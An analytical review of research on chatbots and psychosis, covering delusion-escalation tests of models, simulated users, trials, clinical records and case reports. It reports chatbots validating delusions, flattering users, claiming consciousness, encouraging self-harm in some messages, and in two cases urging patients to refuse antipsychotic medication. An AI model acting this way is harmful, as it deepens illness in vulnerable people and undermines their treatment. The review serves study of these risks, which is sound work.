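In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbots respond as a person moves from the prodrome into psychosis. They wrote 30 messages, one for each day, and sent them all to 15 models in November and December 2025. On day 1 the imaginary user is stressed by work and asks about online privacy. By day 6 he is isolated and wonders whether the content he sees is random. By day 10 he asks whether someone is targeting people like him, and after that he begins to suspect his friends, coworkers and family.

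Four trained psychology students rated every reply on a scale from naive engagement to a stable clinical view, in which the chatbot consistently treated the messages as possible signs of illness. They also recorded whether a chatbot advised the user to take a break from chatbots. Sterna and colleagues sorted most of the models into four trajectories.

| Trajectory | Models | What happened |
|---|---|---|
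| Early alarm | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Raised possible illness on day 3 and advised a break on 28 of the 30 days |
| Recognition without protection | GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | Raised illness on days 7 and 14, settled on that view in the fourth week or just before, and never advised a break |
| Late and unstable recognition | Claude Opus 3, 4 and 4.1, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Raised illness only on day 21 or later, often wavering |
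| Joining in | Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | Never raised illness in 30 days |

As the messages grew stranger, the four models that joined in also offered fewer facts and more emotional support. The four trajectories do not include Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which arguably did best. They raised the possibility of illness on days 5 and 6 and advised a break on more than 20 days. Sterna and colleagues criticise Haiku 4.5, with some justification, for medicalising the user's experiences too soon. By day 3 the user had only slept badly and worried that his devices were watching him, as many healthy people do.

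Each model had only one conversation, so a second run might have placed some of them differently. The user's messages were also scripted, so if a chatbot had talked him out of his suspicions on day 9, he would still have sent the message for day 10. The experiment therefore shows how chatbots respond to someone who is getting worse, but not whether they make that person worse.

### Why the length of a conversation matters

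In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) used a language model to play users with five kinds of vulnerability, including psychosis and mania, in conversations of up to ten exchanges with nine chatbots. Another model scored the chatbots' replies. Over 810 conversations, the chatbots behaved most worryingly towards simulated users with psychosis or mania, and their behaviour worsened faster with those users as the conversation went on. Their behaviour was significantly less worrying when the simulated user was healthy.

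The researchers had told the simulated users to try to provoke failures, so the scores don't describe typical conversations. The automatic scores had a correlation of 0.49 with individual clinicians' ratings, slightly higher than the correlation between clinicians (0.41). This supports the automatic scoring, but the clinicians' limited agreement raises doubts about how clearly anyone can define a bad reply. Newer versions generally did better than older ones, except for xAI's Grok.

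*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on real conversations shared by 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm linked to chatbots. The researchers chose 589 excerpts, averaging about 19 messages, in which the original chatbot (mostly GPT-4o) had behaved badly, and had newer models write their own reply at each point. The original replies showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing the user's delusion, 86% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-5.4 and about 70% for one version of Grok 4.20.

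Part of that improvement comes from how the researchers picked the conversations. They had selected moments when GPT-4o happened to do badly, so its figure dropped from 86% to 50% when they ran it again on the same stretches. The fairer comparison, 50% to 16%, is still a large improvement. These ratings also came from an automatic judge, which matched human annotators about 78% of the time.

Moore and colleagues also added earlier messages from the same conversation to test whether its length affected replies. With 350 more messages, the share of replies to users who had expressed suicidal thoughts that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41%. For GPT-5.4, 100 more messages raised the share of delusional replies by about four percentage points. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, ran one simulated conversation for 116 turns and found large differences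 between models. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini did worst, according to 404 Media, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better.

Long conversations are one way heavy use could do harm that light use does not. Someone who talks to a chatbot all night may get worse replies than someone who asks the same model two questions. The effect depends on the model, and it concerns the length of a conversation rather than the hours a person spends online.

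### Does the chatbot change the user?

In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (March 2026) studied the user's side of the conversation. They took Reddit posts from 2019 by 1,166 people who wrote often in forums about paranoia, hearing voices or feelings of unreality. The comparison group was 18,596 people who wrote in forums on subjects such as cooking and engineering. A language model read five posts by each person and imitated that person in a 34-turn conversation with GPT-5 or one of two small open models, LLaMA-8B and Qwen-8B. A classifier scored each message from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembled delusion-related posts.

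Among simulated users based on the first group, the score rose by about 0.02 per turn with all three models. Among the others, it fell by about 0.013 per turn. The increase was steepest in conversations about whether reality is fake.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because both groups talked to chatbots and the difference between them lies in the users. A model imitating someone who writes about unreality may keep returning to the topic whatever the chatbot replies. A third set of conversations is more persuasive, because the simulated users were the same but the researchers gave the chatbot the score of the user's latest message along with its instructions. In these conversations, the first group's scores fell by about 0.019 a turn with GPT-5, and the chatbot's replies must have caused the difference.

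The score is a rough measure. Some of the forums were about depersonalisation (a feeling of being unreal) or absorbing daydreams, neither of which is psychosis. When two people labelled 100 posts by hand, their labels matched the forum groups 80% of the time.

A simulated user is a language model instructed to play a part. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), for example, the model is told that it is a real person with a body and emotions and should write two to four short sentences at a time. Such a user doesn't lose sleep, stop taking medication or quarrel with family. It has no beliefs that outlast the conversation, and it may go along with whatever its partner suggests, since language models tend to agree. Two models can then push each other to extremes that few people would reach. Shimgekar and colleagues accept this and call their conversations stress tests, but they also point out that simulation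 lets researchers study a risk without exposing vulnerable people to it.

These tests therefore support part of the case that chatbots aggravate psychosis. They show that many chatbots have encouraged users who seemed to be losing touch with reality. Only studies of real people can test whether this encouragement makes users sicker.

### Randomised trials on people

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a mode of interaction, such as text or voice, and to a type of conversation, but let them decide how long to chat each day. Those who chatted longer ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and with more problematic use.

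People often cite the month-long trial by Fang and colleagues as experimental evidence that heavy chatbot use causes loneliness, but participants were not randomly assigned to heavy use. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but something that arose during the month could still have caused both heavy use and loneliness. Average loneliness and time spent with other people both fell over the month, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

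In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants felt less lonely after each of seven daily sessions with a companion chatbot, and on four of the seven days they were clearly less lonely than a control group. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks on either a companion chatbot or word games, and found that the chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or social health. Sessions this short provide little evidence about people who chat for hours. Brief relief from loneliness could explain why lonely people come back.

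In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and similar tasks. A browser extension blocked 36 services, and the researchers checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device.

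Loneliness fell by 0.10 of a standard deviation more in the group that gave up AI for 14 days than in the group that gave it up for one day. This is a small effect, roughly the difference between the 50th and the 46th percentile. The 14-day group also reported more contact with people in person, and some described asking friends or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. Two weeks after the trial they were still less lonely. Their emotional state did not change.

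The effect of stopping did not depend on how much time people spent with AI each day. If harm simply increased with use, the heaviest users should have gained the most. People who had held an account for longer did gain more, which may mean that years of use matter more than hours a day, or that early adopters differ from people who joined later.

About 14% of the 14-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 26% of the one-day group. About a fifth of those who finished the 14 days broke the rules. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness, so some may have reported what they thought the researchers hoped for. The trial also left out anyone unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most attached to it.

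Even so, the trial gives better evidence than a panel study can. In the Character.AI panel, for example, 108 of the 439 people whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed again had chosen to stop using chatbots, whereas the trial assigned people at random. Zhao and colleagues' result also suggests that loneliness, one of the suspected shared causes, can be partly a result of chatbot use.

None of these trials measured psychotic or manic symptoms, and none recruited people at high risk. They cannot show whether chatbots affect psychosis.

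### A trial of using chatbots less

No ethics committee would let researchers assign people who may be developing psychosis to chat for five hours a day. Participants would gain nothing and would risk a psychotic episode, which could make them lose a job or a year of university. Anyone who became psychotic during the trial might also lose the ability to judge whether to leave it.

Assigning heavy users to chat less is far easier to defend, because it removes a suspected hazard. It still carries some risk, since a chatbot may be a lonely person's only confidant, and most young people who ask one for emotional advice tell nobody else. Researchers should therefore reduce use gradually, and each participant should have a clinician to call.

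The most informative participants would be adults in treatment, either at a high-risk clinic or after a first episode, who use chatbots for more than, say, two hours a day. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* found that interactions that worsened psychosis were most common among first-episode patients, so these patients have the most to gain. Researchers could look for other participants with the questionnaire and cutoff of 20 that Buck and Maheux used, followed by a full interview.

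Half of the participants would be limited to 30 minutes of chatbot use a day, with no access at night, and the other half would use chatbots as usual. Both groups would see their clinicians equally often. Interviewers who did not know who was in which group would rate symptoms every two weeks for three months, and wrist monitors would record sleep. Participants would share their usage records from every service, since a browser extension misses most of what people do on their phones.

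A second random assignment could separate the effect of hours from the effect of flattery by giving half of each group a chatbot set to question unusual beliefs, much as Shimgekar and colleagues did with their simulated users. If limiting hours helped and the more sceptical chatbot did not, lost sleep or less time with other people would be the more likely cause. If only the sceptical chatbot helped, companies could reduce the harm without limiting anyone's hours.

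If symptoms eased in the group with the limit, that would mean heavy use had been making the illness worse, whatever had started it. If people used chatbots much less and their symptoms stayed the same, the warning-sign explanation would be much better supported, at least for patients like these. Neither result would show whether chatbots can make a healthy person ill.

A first trial would have to measure symptoms, because counting transitions to psychosis would require many more participants. It would need about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 of a standard deviation in symptoms, or about 440 if a fifth dropped out. If 15% of high-risk participants became psychotic within a year and the limit reduced that to 10%, a trial that counted transitions would need about 1,360 heavy users. If a fifth of high-risk patients use chatbots heavily, researchers would have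 to screen about 6,800 high-risk patients to find them, more than three times as many as the 43 sites of the AMP SCZ programme have recruited.

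## Clinical records, case reports and chat logs

Until someone runs such a trial, the evidence about people who became psychotic comes from their medical notes and saved chatbot conversations. In October 2026, Zachary Bergson and colleagues published a search of the notes at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where clinicians had seen more patients arriving with delusions about AI. The search covered 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and mid-April 2026.

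An earlier version of the paper, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, describes how the researchers searched records for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", then discarded records unrelated to AI and patients whose main diagnosis did not include psychosis. That left 73 people. Three raters read their notes and judged that 28 had a psychosis linked to chatbot use and that 17 had used a chatbot in a neutral way. The other 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes did not show any chatbot use.

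According to *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026), 61% of patients with chatbot-linked psychosis were in their first episode, compared with 29% of patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it.

### Why so few patients turned up

The 28 patients are 0.013% of the 215,712 people treated, or about one in 7,700. That understates how common the problem is among people with psychosis, because the total includes people treated for anxiety, depression or anything else.

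Torous told the Harvard Gazette that after reading about "AI psychosis" in the news he expected a wave of patients in Boston, but it never came. Vanderbilt's clinicians did notice a rise, but both accounts can be true. Twenty-eight patients in 40 months is about one every six weeks across a whole medical centre, so a psychiatrist who treats a few hundred people would probably never see one.

Torous also says people are not coming to hospital and saying that AI caused their illness. This is weaker evidence, because someone who thinks a chatbot has revealed a hidden truth has no reason to blame it.

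In Denmark, Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard had already made a similar search (described in Petrova 2026, *AI and mental health*). They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings, which ChatGPT supplied, in more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients treated in one region between September 2022 and June 2025. They found 181 matching notes on 126 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen read the notes separately, settled disagreements by discussion, and concluded that chatbots might have harmed 38 of the patients.

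The most common harm was worsened delusions, in 11 patients. Six had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves, five had used a chatbot to count calories during an eating disorder, and fewer than five had mania or a milder form of it. Thirty-two patients had used chatbots in ways that looked constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness, and 20 had used them for practical tasks.

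### What clinicians happen to write down

Only about 0.2% of the Danish patients had a chatbot mentioned in their notes. If one patient in ten had used one, there would have been about 5,400 users, and the notes of about 2% of them would have mentioned a chatbot. Neither hospital system asked every patient about chatbots, so a case was counted only if the patient or a relative raised the subject and a clinician chose to record it. Østergaard told Aarhus University's *New research* that the 38 patients were "the tip of the iceberg".

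The missing patients are probably not a random sample. A psychiatrist has more reason to record that a chatbot confirmed a patient's conspiracy theory than that it helped with a job application, so the notes are likely to overstate the share of users who come to harm. They also miss harm in patients who keep their conversations secret. These two biases have opposite effects, and nobody knows which is larger, so comparing the 38 harmed patients with the 32 who seemed helped can't show whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

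Mentions of chatbots in the Danish notes increased over time. Østergaard attributes part of the increase to staff becoming more aware of the technology, which would raise the count even if patients' behaviour had not changed.

The notes also contain little about any one patient. Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026), a Russian newspaper's report on the Vanderbilt study, gives a total of 187 episodes mentioning AI among the 73 patients, an average of between two and three each. A note such as "talks to ChatGPT all night, believes he has solved physics" would be enough to link chatbot use to mental illness, but it wouldn't show which began first.

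Clinicians could fix much of this by asking every patient the same questions. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) recommend that psychiatrists take a "technological history" as part of every assessment. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that psychiatrists should keep asking patients how much they use AI and for what.

### Four roles for a chatbot

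The Vanderbilt raters also judged what part the chatbot played in each of the 28 cases. They used four categories from a paper in *The Lancet Digital Health* by Matthew Flathers, a software engineer; Spencer Roux, who has lived with schizophrenia; and Torous.

| Role | What the chatbot does | A case that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Sets off new symptoms in someone who was healthy | A father's question about pi grew into more than 300 hours of conversation and delusions about formulas that alter reality |
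| Amplifier | Worsens symptoms that were already there | A patient who was managing well stays up all night in an imaginary romance with a chatbot, sleeps less and sees fewer people |
| Co-author | Helps to develop a harmful story or plan | A man broke into Windsor Castle with a crossbow after his AI companion had encouraged his plan to kill the Queen |
| Object | Becomes what the delusion is about | A person who is developing schizophrenia decides that a chatbot has supernatural powers |

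The raters classed 18 patients (64%) as amplifier cases and 6 (21%) as object cases. If each patient received one rating, the remaining four were catalyst or co-author cases. Torous, too, considers catalysts very rare.

Three of the roles correspond to explanations for heavy use. As a catalyst, the chatbot causes the illness, and as an amplifier, it aggravates it. The object role is closest to a symptom, since Torous expects the person with schizophrenia in the last example to go on developing it even without the chatbot. The scheme has no role for a shared cause, so raters have no category for a patient whose sleeplessness led to both the chatting and the psychosis.

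The categories also measure two different things. Catalyst and amplifier depend on whether the symptoms or the chatbot use came first, while object and co-author depend on what the patient believed or planned. A patient can worship a chatbot that is also making the illness worse, so a rater who must choose one role will have to leave out one of those facts.

Catalyst cases are scarce partly because of how the roles were defined. Of the 28 patients, 17 were in a first episode and 18 were rated as amplifier cases, so at least seven must have been both. In the Harvard Gazette, Torous describes the amplifier role as worsening symptoms in patients with a documented history of psychosis or delusions, which people in a first episode seldom have. The raters must therefore have counted milder or different symptoms as the illness that the chatbot amplified. This is reasonable if the patients were in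 a prodrome. But someone with ordinary anxiety who became delusional for the first time after a month of intense chatting could also be rated an amplifier case, although the psychosis was new. Nobody has validated the rating system clinically, and the raters had to reconstruct each patient's earlier condition from notes written after the crisis. The small number of catalyst ratings is therefore weak evidence that chatbots rarely start a psychosis.

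### Why first episodes stand out

Among patients with chatbot-linked psychosis, 17 of 28 (61%) were in a first episode, compared with 8 of 28 (29%) in the other group. The odds were about 3.9 times as high in the chatbot group (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 12). Chance is an unlikely explanation, but the true difference could be small or very large.

Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, interprets the figure as a sign that people in a first episode may be especially vulnerable to chatbots that validate distorted beliefs. On this interpretation, the chatbot does damage while beliefs are still forming and the person might still be talked out of them.

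The same figure is also consistent with heavy chatbot use being a warning sign. A person whose world has started to feel strange wants an explanation, and a chatbot will offer one at any hour without reacting with alarm. Someone in a fifth episode already has a diagnosis and a psychiatrist, so they may have less need to ask. Sheffield says both that people in the early stages are "hungry for answers", which explains why they turn to chatbots, and that the chatbots could then make the psychosis worse.

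Age alone could produce the pattern, because the peak years for psychosis to begin are also years of frequent chatbot use. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites RAND's finding that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice. The 17 neutral users provide a rough check, since they used chatbots too. If age fully explained the pattern, a similar share of them should have been in a first episode. The share was significantly lower, though 17 people are too few to settle the matter. Doctors may also take fuller histories at a first episode, when they don't yet know what is wrong, and so learn about chatbot use more often.

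To tell whether chatbots worsen the onset of illness or patients only turn to them for answers, researchers would have to compare first-episode patients with each other. If chatbots do worsen the onset, patients whose chatbot agreed with their suspicions should have become ill faster or more severely than patients whose chatbot questioned those suspicions. If not, the replies should have made little difference.

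### The GPT-4o argument

Of the 28 cases of chatbot-linked psychosis, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the Vanderbilt researchers connect this with that model's sycophancy. The search covered about 40 months, and the release came about 17 months in. If cases had arrived at a steady rate, about 16 of the 28 would have come after the release, so the increase is probably real.

Chatbot use was increasing too. ChatGPT came out the day before the search period began, so use started close to zero. If use among Vanderbilt's patients then grew at a steady rate, and every user ran the same risk whatever the model, about 81% of use, and therefore about 23 of the 28 cases, would have come after GPT-4o's release. If growth sped up, the expected number would be higher. The 24 cases observed after the release are therefore about as many as would be expected if GPT-4o were no more harmful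 than its predecessor.

Growing awareness among doctors, especially after the news stories of 2025, would change the count in the same direction. The word "ChatGPT" identified only 15 of the 28 patients. Some of the other 13 may also have used ChatGPT, but some may never have used GPT-4o.

GPT-4o may have contributed to these cases, since it did badly in several of the experiments on delusional messages, but the dates alone can't establish that it did. A better test would be whether new cases fell after GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, a period the search covers because it ran until the following April. Users and publicity were both still growing then, so a fall would be hard to explain by anything other than the change of model.

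### What came first in four patients

Case reports are more detailed than clinical notes, and a few include the chatbot conversations. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe Ms A, a 26-year-old medical professional in San Francisco who had never been psychotic or manic. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate. She also described a long-standing tendency to magical thinking. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier.

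Ms A had already gone 36 hours without sleep while on call when she began using GPT-4o, partly for everyday tasks and partly to find out whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself. During another sleepless night she gave it details about him and urged it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT replied that it could not replace her brother, but it also listed traces he had left online and mentioned emerging tools for "digital resurrection". It added, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with him.

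Her doctors stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and gave her antipsychotic drugs, and she left hospital after seven days, free of delusions. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the other two medicines. She went back to using ChatGPT, which she named Alfred. It now ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, after sleeping little because of air travel, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She spent three more days in hospital.

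The two episodes allow a crude comparison, since lost sleep, the stimulant and long conversations with a chatbot preceded both, but the chatbot strongly encouraged her delusions only before the first. Pierre and colleagues accept that the second episode supports a more coincidental role for chatbots. They also think the logs show that ChatGPT helped to form her original delusions, which a television or radio could not have done. The relapse doesn't contradict that, because she may have carried over the belief about her brother from the first episode without needing fresh encouragement. Sleep loss is the more plausible trigger, with the chatbot supplying much of the delusions' content. She became delusional despite her professional experience with language models, the technology behind chatbots.

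*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s in London with no psychiatric history who took a large dose of magic mushrooms, with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, at a recreational event. After taking the drugs, he slept about five hours in total over the next six nights and talked at length with GPT-4o about what he took to be a spiritual awakening.

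The transcript is mostly praise, with some sensible advice, including to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, one reply was "You're not crazy… you might be a prototype for what's next." ChatGPT also played down the possibility of mania, even after he reached the hospital, and discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic doctors had just prescribed. He refused it, citing the chatbot's advice. Doctors then detained him under the Mental Health Act, and he accepted the drug on the ward.

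Shah and Morrin think the drugs are more likely to be the cause and consider any contribution from the chatbot speculative. That is fair for the start of the mania, but the patient himself named the chatbot as an influence on his refusal of treatment, and delaying treatment is harmful whatever caused the illness. The hospital's care plan included "no ChatGPT", and his symptoms eased over two weeks, but by then he was also sleeping, taking medication and free of recreational drugs.

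In a Canadian case, the psychosis began before the patient's private chatbot conversations. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission, and who avoided water for fear of dissolving them. He was already a patient in a first-episode programme, and six weeks of antipsychotic treatment had barely helped, when his parents reported that he had become more secretive. He had spent a few hours each evening on games and social media, but now spent his evenings in private conversations with a chatbot he called Noah.

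Noah agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. Since the heavy use followed the diagnosis, it can't have caused the illness, and a researcher who knew only that a heavy user was psychotic would get the order of events backwards. But the use may have made the illness last longer. His doctors switched him to a monthly injection, so he no longer had to decide each day whether to take his pills, and agreed with him on limits to his chatbot use. Over about three months he held his delusions less firmly and used the chatbot less. His improvement closely tracked the injections, so the missed medication probably mattered more than the conversations themselves.

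*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl in London whose chatbot use began well before her crisis. Her parents took away her phone and found thousands of messages going back three months. The chatbot had told her that a boy returned her feelings, and its answers to questions about past lives suggested she had supernatural powers. She later said she used to stay up for five hours a night with it, and that "it was like a replacement friend".

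She arrived at hospital after a week without sleep, with grandiose delusions and hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. She had probably caught a virus and had been drinking energy drinks. She also had a history of anxiety and low mood, had been bullied, and had a family history of mood disorder. Her mania cleared within three weeks of treatment, but she became depressed about two months after she first came to hospital, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. The diagnosis and family history suggest that she was vulnerable before she had the chatbot, but losing five hours of sleep a night could well have hastened her first episode.

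Only the girl's chatbot use would have given much time to act. Ms A's began after the sleep loss and seems to have led to hospital within days, and the man's took about a week. The 19-year-old's could only have been a sign that treatment was failing. A weekly or monthly check on hours of use would have flagged the girl but probably missed both adults with no earlier psychosis.

Doctors write up striking cases, so four of them cannot represent patients in general. Selection also affects attempts to describe a typical case. According to Au Yeung and colleagues, most reported cases start with everyday use and drift gradually into delusions about spiritual awakening, a conscious AI or a mutual romance, usually without hallucinations. They ask whether this is a distinct illness. A separate diagnosis might prompt doctors to ask about chatbots and give researchers common criteria, but doctors can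 already record chatbot use under existing diagnoses as something that set off or prolonged an episode. Waiting to create a new diagnosis seems better, because the reported cases come largely from journalists, who learn about chatbots' part in an illness from saved conversations. These show a person's beliefs far better than whether they heard voices, so hallucinations may have been missed. The girl had both delusions and hallucinations.

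### Inside the conversations

Saved conversations have an advantage over medical notes because nobody has to remember what the chatbot wrote. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the logs of 19 chatbot users who had reported psychological harm or whose relatives had reported it. Some logs came through a public survey and others through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of more than 20,000 messages a person. Half the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was 82, so a minority of very long ones contained much of the material.

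The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, such as "the user expresses isolation" or "the chatbot claims to be conscious". A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, applied the codes to every message. On 560 messages that people also labelled, it matched the majority of the human raters 78% of the time. After allowing for chance, its agreement with them was 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.61 among the human raters themselves. The figures that follow are therefore approximate.

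Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots claimed or implied that they were conscious or had feelings in 21.2% of theirs, and attributed grand importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. The paper reports some form of sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80% in another. These figures are inflated because the most common sycophancy codes include summarising what the user has just written, which counsellors do routinely. The attribution of grand importance is more worrying because it could reinforce a developing grandiose delusion.

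In the logs, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply consciousness. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Moore and colleagues allow that romance may keep people talking, or that people who are already absorbed may both declare their love and keep talking. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help after 56% of the 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and encouraged or assisted self-harm after about 10%.

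Jared Moore told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, that chatbots "encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals. The logs support "play a role in" better than "encourage". All 19 logs came from users or relatives who reported harm, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. They did not compare these users with people who used the same models just as heavily and stayed well. GPT-4o wrote most of the messages whose model the researchers could identify, and it may have flattered contented users just as often.

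A much larger study by Sharma and colleagues, described in *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026), partly fills that gap. It examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Where Claude's replies risked distorting a user's view of reality, the main mechanism was again sycophantic agreement. Users built on the beliefs Claude had confirmed and seldom asked it to test them. The study measured the potential for distortion but did not track users' health.

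The 19 users may also differ from the Vanderbilt patients. Only four gave their age, and all were between 30 and 55, well past the usual age for a first psychotic episode. Researchers had accounts from many of the users and journalists' reporting on some, but not a clinical history for each person showing when sleep, mood or suspicion first changed. Comparing dated messages with such histories could settle the order of events. López González reports that psychiatrists at UCSF, working with Stanford, hope to learn from patients' logs.

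## Finding early signs of illness in digital traces

Phones record when their owners move, call and sleep, and Google and Facebook keep dated archives of searches and messages. For more than a decade, psychiatrists have tested whether such records change before someone falls ill. They call this digital phenotyping, which Elbarbary and Shoib (2026) define in *Digital doppelgangers in psychiatry* as measuring a person's behaviour moment by moment through their own devices. Few if any researchers have used chat logs to predict psychosis, so the best guide is research on searches, posts, phone data and speech.

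### Comparing a person with others or with their own past

Suppose a programming student sends a chatbot about 150 messages a day, give or take 40, and an art student sends about 20, give or take 10. One day the programmer sends 160 and the art student sends 60. A rule that compares people with each other, such as flagging anyone who sends more than 100 messages, picks out the programmer, whose day was ordinary. A rule that compares people with their own past uses this sum:

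(today's number − usual number) ÷ usual variation

The programmer scores 0.25 and the art student scores 4, so only the art student stands out.

Software can help identify who is at risk by comparing people with each other, and it can detect a change in someone by comparing them with their own past. But if it compares each month only with the one before, it can miss a slow change. Someone whose chatbot use doubles over a year increases it by only about 6% a month, which is easily mistaken for normal variation. Since a prodrome can last for years, the software needs a long record from before the prodrome began, and many chatbot users have no such record.

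Behaviour also changes for reasons unrelated to illness. Elbarbary and Shoib list shift work, travel, religious observance, deliberate breaks from technology and shared devices, and suggest letting patients add notes to explain such changes. A new chatbot model can also change how everyone uses the service overnight, so researchers would have to subtract the change among all users before treating one person's change as a sign of illness.

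### Searches and Facebook messages before a first admission

Researchers at Zucker Hillside Hospital in New York ran the studies that come closest to using chat logs. Patients downloaded and shared their Google or Facebook archives, and the researchers matched the dates with hospital records. They recruited mostly from the same clinics, so the studies probably share some patients and are not fully independent evidence.

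*Identifying emerging mental illness utilizing search engine activity* (Birnbaum, Wen and colleagues, 2020) analysed 405,523 searches by 36 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder, 38 with a mood disorder without psychosis and 31 healthy volunteers. It covered the year before each patient's first psychiatric admission. The healthy volunteers searched more than twice as often as the patients, and the patients did not search more as their admission approached. If chatbot use follows the same pattern, many people developing psychosis will be lighter users than average, and screening based on amount of use will miss them. It may not, because chatbots, unlike search engines, hold conversations and offer company.

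Over the whole year, people with schizophrenia-type disorders searched more between midnight and 6 a.m. than the healthy volunteers did. But they searched less during those hours in the six months before admission than in the six months before that. So whether their night-time searching looks high depends on whether it is compared with the volunteers' or with their own in earlier months.

Birnbaum, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *Utilizing Machine Learning on Internet Search Activity to Support the Diagnostic Process*, trained software to tell 42 patients from 74 healthy volunteers, using the patients' searches from the four weeks before their first admission. Its area under the curve was 0.74. This measures ranking in the same way as the risk calculator's concordance index, so guessing would score 0.5. The software correctly identified 48% of the patients and 86% of the volunteers. Many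 relatives would already have noticed that something was wrong in those four weeks.

In *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images*, Birnbaum, Norel and colleagues (2020) collected 3.4 million messages and 142,390 images from the Facebook accounts of 223 people. Using up to 18 months of data from before a first admission, their software scored 0.76 at telling people with schizophrenia-type disorders from healthy volunteers, and 0.72 at telling them from people with mood disorders.

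The researchers then tested each three-month period separately. The software scored 0.69 in the last three months before admission and 0.70 more than a year before. They suggest that it did no better close to admission because each period contained less data, but that applies equally to the earlier periods. An early symptom should become easier to detect as the illness develops. The software may instead have recognised lasting differences between the groups, which could be signs of long-standing vulnerability or be unrelated to illness. For example, 67% of the schizophrenia group were men, compared with 29% of the volunteers. The researchers found no link between sex and language within either group, which makes sex a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. However, both patient groups did differ more from the volunteers in their swearing and angry language as admission approached.

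### Why relapse is an easier target

Up to 80% of people with a psychotic disorder relapse within five years, according to *Using smartphone-based assessment of social experience to predict relapse in first-episode psychosis* (2026). At a constant rate, that would be up to 28% a year, about 600 times the highest rate of first episodes in the European cities that Di Forti's team studied. Software therefore has more examples of relapse to learn from. Unlike most people about to have a first episode, known patients also have a clinician who can ask for consent, check an alarm and remember what happened before the last episode.

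Even so, the results for relapse are modest. *Detecting relapse in youth with psychotic disorders* (Birnbaum, Ernala and colleagues, 2019) draws on 52,815 Facebook posts from 51 patients who had relapsed at least once. In the month before a relapse, patients posted about 12 times between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with four to five times in a healthy month. They also swore more and wrote less about work, friends and health.

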